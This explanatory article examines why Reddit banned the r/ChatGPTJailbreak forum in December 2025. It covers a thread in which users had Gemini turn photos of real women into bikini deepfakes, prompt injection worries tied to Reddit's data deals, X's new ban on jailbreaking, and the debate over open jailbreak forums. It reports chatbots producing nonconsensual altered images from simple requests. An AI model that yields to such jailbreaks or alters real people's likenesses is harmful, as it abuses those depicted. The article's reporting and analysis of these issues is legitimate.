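Reddit had explained some earlier bans more fully. When it closed r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, in June 2020, it cited a policy against communities that "promote hate based on identity or vulnerability", according to Fortune (2020). But Reddit also banned other subreddits without explanation. Writers at the technology site Notebookcheck decided in December 2025 to start a subreddit for their readers, and Reddit banned it within minutes, according to Tarasov, one of the writers. An automatic spam filter might explain that ban, but it is less likely to explain the closure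 of a large forum that had been open for almost three years.

WIRED published its report on 23 December, and Mwende (2025) summarised it for the Kenyan newspaper The Star in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*. The report described a thread in which users exchanged ways to make Google's Gemini change the clothes in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and somebody replied with a fake. WIRED alerted Reddit, whose safety team removed the request and the fake. A spokesperson said that Reddit's rules "prohibit nonconsensual intimate media, including the behavior in question", and that Reddit had banned the subreddit. Drecksler (2025), in *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis*, identified the subreddit as r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

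Google and OpenAI said they already prohibited such images. Google told WIRED that its policies ban using its tools to make sexually explicit content. OpenAI said it had loosened some restrictions earlier in 2025 on showing adult bodies in nonsexual situations, but that it still barred users from altering a person's likeness without consent. In WIRED's own limited tests, however, requests in basic English produced bikini pictures from photographs of fully clothed women.

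### Whether WIRED contacted Reddit before the ban

If WIRED contacted Reddit before 18 December, its questions may have prompted the ban. If it did so later, they played no part.

Neither Mwende nor Drecksler gives a date for WIRED's inquiry, so it is uncertain whether WIRED contacted Reddit before or after the ban. Reddit removed one request and one picture after hearing from WIRED, which hints that the forum was still open, because a ban would have closed every thread at once. But WIRED's reporters could have saved the thread before the ban and asked about it afterwards, and Reddit might then have deleted a picture that people could still reach through a direct link.

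Even if WIRED wrote to Reddit before the ban, its questions may not have caused it. Reddit also looks for violations with automated tools and acts on user reports, so its staff may already have been examining the forum.

### Rule 8 and the rule on intimate images

Rule 8 protects the operation of Reddit's website, so an attack that stopped its pages from loading would clearly violate it. Posting a jailbreak prompt is a much less obvious violation, since the prompt is meant for a chatbot that another company runs. Using the prompt in ChatGPT may break OpenAI's rules, but it doesn't stop Reddit from working.

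The rule that the spokesperson described, Rule 3, protects the people shown in pictures. Reddit revised it in June 2023. The accompanying policy is titled "Never Post Intimate or Sexually Explicit Media of Someone Without Their Consent", according to *A Mainstream Contributor To Sexual Exploitation* by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group. In an earlier document, NCOSE (2023) noted that the policy also covers faked pictures and requests for deepfakes. The technology site Hypertext reported that the policy exempts AI-generated sexual images of fictional people.

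Under these rules, it matters whether the person in an image is real. Getting a chatbot to draw an invented character naked would not have broken Rule 3, but asking one to replace a real woman's sari with a bikini did, as Reddit's spokesperson interpreted the rule. If Reddit closed the forum over such requests, Rule 3 would have been the obvious one to cite.

### Possible reasons for the ban

Image abuse is the best-supported explanation for the ban, despite the mismatch with Rule 8. Reddit confirmed that the behaviour in the thread broke its rules. Its moderators are supposed to remove and report such material, but the request and the fake were still up when WIRED alerted the company. Drecksler also noted that recent updates to Google's and OpenAI's image models had made these alterations more realistic, which could explain why Reddit banned the forum after tolerating it for years.

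But the published evidence comes from a single thread, and Reddit did not close every forum where such material appeared. NCOSE reported after the 2023 rule change that it was still finding sexual images posted without consent on Reddit, and posts offering to make deepfakes for money. NCOSE campaigns against Reddit's handling of sexual content, so it had reason to stress the failures. Still, its findings suggest that one offending thread would not normally get a whole subreddit banned.

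According to PiunikaWeb, some users speculated that jailbreak prompts might interfere with Reddit's deals to share data with companies such as OpenAI. This explanation fits Rule 8 better. An AI system that reads a Reddit page may treat text on it as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. A forum full of jailbreak prompts could therefore be a nuisance to companies that feed Reddit posts to their models.

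Reddit cared about who used its data. In August 2025 it said it would block the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive, according to *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* (Willison, 2025). But nobody has pointed to a case in which a post on r/ChatGPTJailbreak disrupted Reddit or one of its customers. Closing one forum would also have solved only part of the problem, because members of r/ChatGPT discussed jailbreaks too. That forum was still open in January 2026, when Dai and colleagues updated their figures from it.

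Others thought Reddit wanted to discourage talk about jailbreaks. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion article on an AI blog, argues that Reddit wanted this because such talk embarrasses AI companies. Its evidence is that Reddit had tolerated the forum for years, then closed it suddenly, citing a rule that did not clearly fit and describing no specific harm.

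These are fair complaints about Reddit's explanation, but they are weak evidence of its motive. A company might give a vague reason to hide something, because its lawyers prefer brevity, or because an employee picked the wrong rule from a list. RoboRhythms also notes that Reddit's 2024 transparency report attributed most action against subreddits to the company's own policies rather than to government requests. That makes a government order less likely, but it doesn't show whether an AI company complained privately.

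### X's rule against jailbreaking

X announced new terms of service on 16 December, two days before Reddit's ban. The company said in *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it had added prohibitions "against interfering with the services", wording close to that of Rule 8. The terms, which took effect on 15 January 2026, define misuse to include attempts to get around the platform's controls through jailbreaking, prompt engineering or prompt injection. The equivalent list in X's 2024 terms did not include this wording, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. PiunikaWeb reported that people who broke the rule could lose their accounts.

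PiunikaWeb wrote that the two changes looked like part of a "coordinated effort" by large platforms, and added that GitHub, a site for sharing code, was removing repositories. It gave no evidence that the companies had been in contact. X's new wording was also part of a general revision that covered lawsuits and age checks, and X had probably begun drafting that revision well before Reddit closed the forum.

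X also had a more direct reason to prohibit jailbreaking, because its users can talk to the chatbot Grok on the platform, and anyone who jailbreaks Grok there is bypassing controls on X's own service. The clause that CryptoSlate quotes doesn't clearly forbid posting a ChatGPT jailbreak on X, which would be closer to what r/ChatGPTJailbreak's members did. It also wouldn't clearly have covered the people who used Grok to sexualise photographs of women that winter, since many of them had asked for the images without using a jailbreak.

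### The dispute over closing the forum

The argument for keeping jailbreak forums public is that other people can learn from them. In 2023, Fortune described jailbreakers as exposing potential security holes, but warned that their methods could produce dangerous information and hate speech. Shen and colleagues' tests and Piet and colleagues' detector depended on prompts from public forums. Dai and colleagues make a similar case for public posts in general. They consider Reddit's users a poor sample of ChatGPT users, but a valuable one for researchers who can't see OpenAI's internal data.

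RoboRhythms adds that private groups lack the pressure of an open forum, where people can challenge bad ideas. It argues that Reddit should have separated reckless misuse from legitimate experiments, and that closing the forum scattered what its members had learned without fixing any weakness in the chatbots.

The Gemini thread only partly supports this argument. One user publicly asked for a fake picture of a real woman, and another made it. But WIRED could find the thread and get the picture removed because the forum was public. A reporter might never have seen the same exchange in a private group.

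If basic English was enough to make the pictures, as WIRED's tests suggest, closing the forum kept little technical knowledge from anyone. But the person who posted the photograph relied on somebody else to make the fake, and a ban can disrupt that kind of help even when the method is common knowledge. It also removes a place where fakes can spread. Although OpenAI or Google can fix a weakness after reading about it, they can't recall a picture that people have already copied.

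Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, called "abusively sexualised images" one of the main risks of image generators, according to Mwende. She wanted more attention to how people use the tools and how to address the harm.

Researchers can also disclose a weakness without publishing the method. When the BBC reported in 2026 on Mindgard's prompt for getting graphic pictures from ChatGPT, it withheld the wording, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. That caution was sensible, since Mindgard said slightly altered versions of the prompt still produced disturbing pictures.

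This approach works well for a security firm that can get a reporter's attention. It is less useful to an amateur with one idea, and most people who shared jailbreak prompts in 2023 did so only once. It also prevents other researchers from testing the prompt. The case for an open forum is stronger for jailbreaks that produce only text, which may have no identifiable victim, than for those that alter photographs of real people.

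### Where the members went

PiunikaWeb reported on the day of the ban that Discord servers were "filling up" with people from the forum and that some members were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls. It did not name the servers or say how many people had joined.

Discord was a natural place to go, since jailbreakers were already using it in 2023. Shen and colleagues' work there shows that researchers can follow jailbreakers to Discord, though researchers need to find the servers and get in. Discord's policy against intimate media made or shared without consent covers AI-generated sexual imagery, so sexual deepfakes were still prohibited there.

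The separate ChatGPTJailbreak site, whose web address was registered on 20 December, runs on Lemmy, free software for building forums similar to Reddit's. URLert, a website assessment service, lists the operator only as "ChatGPTJailbreak Community", so it is unclear whether the subreddit's moderators were involved. It describes the site as low-traffic, at about 1.8 millionth in a ranking of the most visited domains. The ranking doesn't show how many members the site has, but it suggests that most of the subreddit's 229,000 members did not become regular visitors.

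There are no known figures for how many members moved to other subreddits or gave up jailbreaking, and no known reports that the moderators appealed against the ban or that Reddit reopened the forum in 2026.

Reddit's restrictions on the Internet Archive also make the forum's last months hard to study. Under the policy announced in August 2025, the archive could save Reddit's home page but not individual posts, comments or user profiles. When Reddit closed the forum, the public probably lost access to any threads from that autumn that nobody had saved elsewhere. Without them, outsiders can't check how often members asked for pictures of real people, or how often moderators removed such requests.
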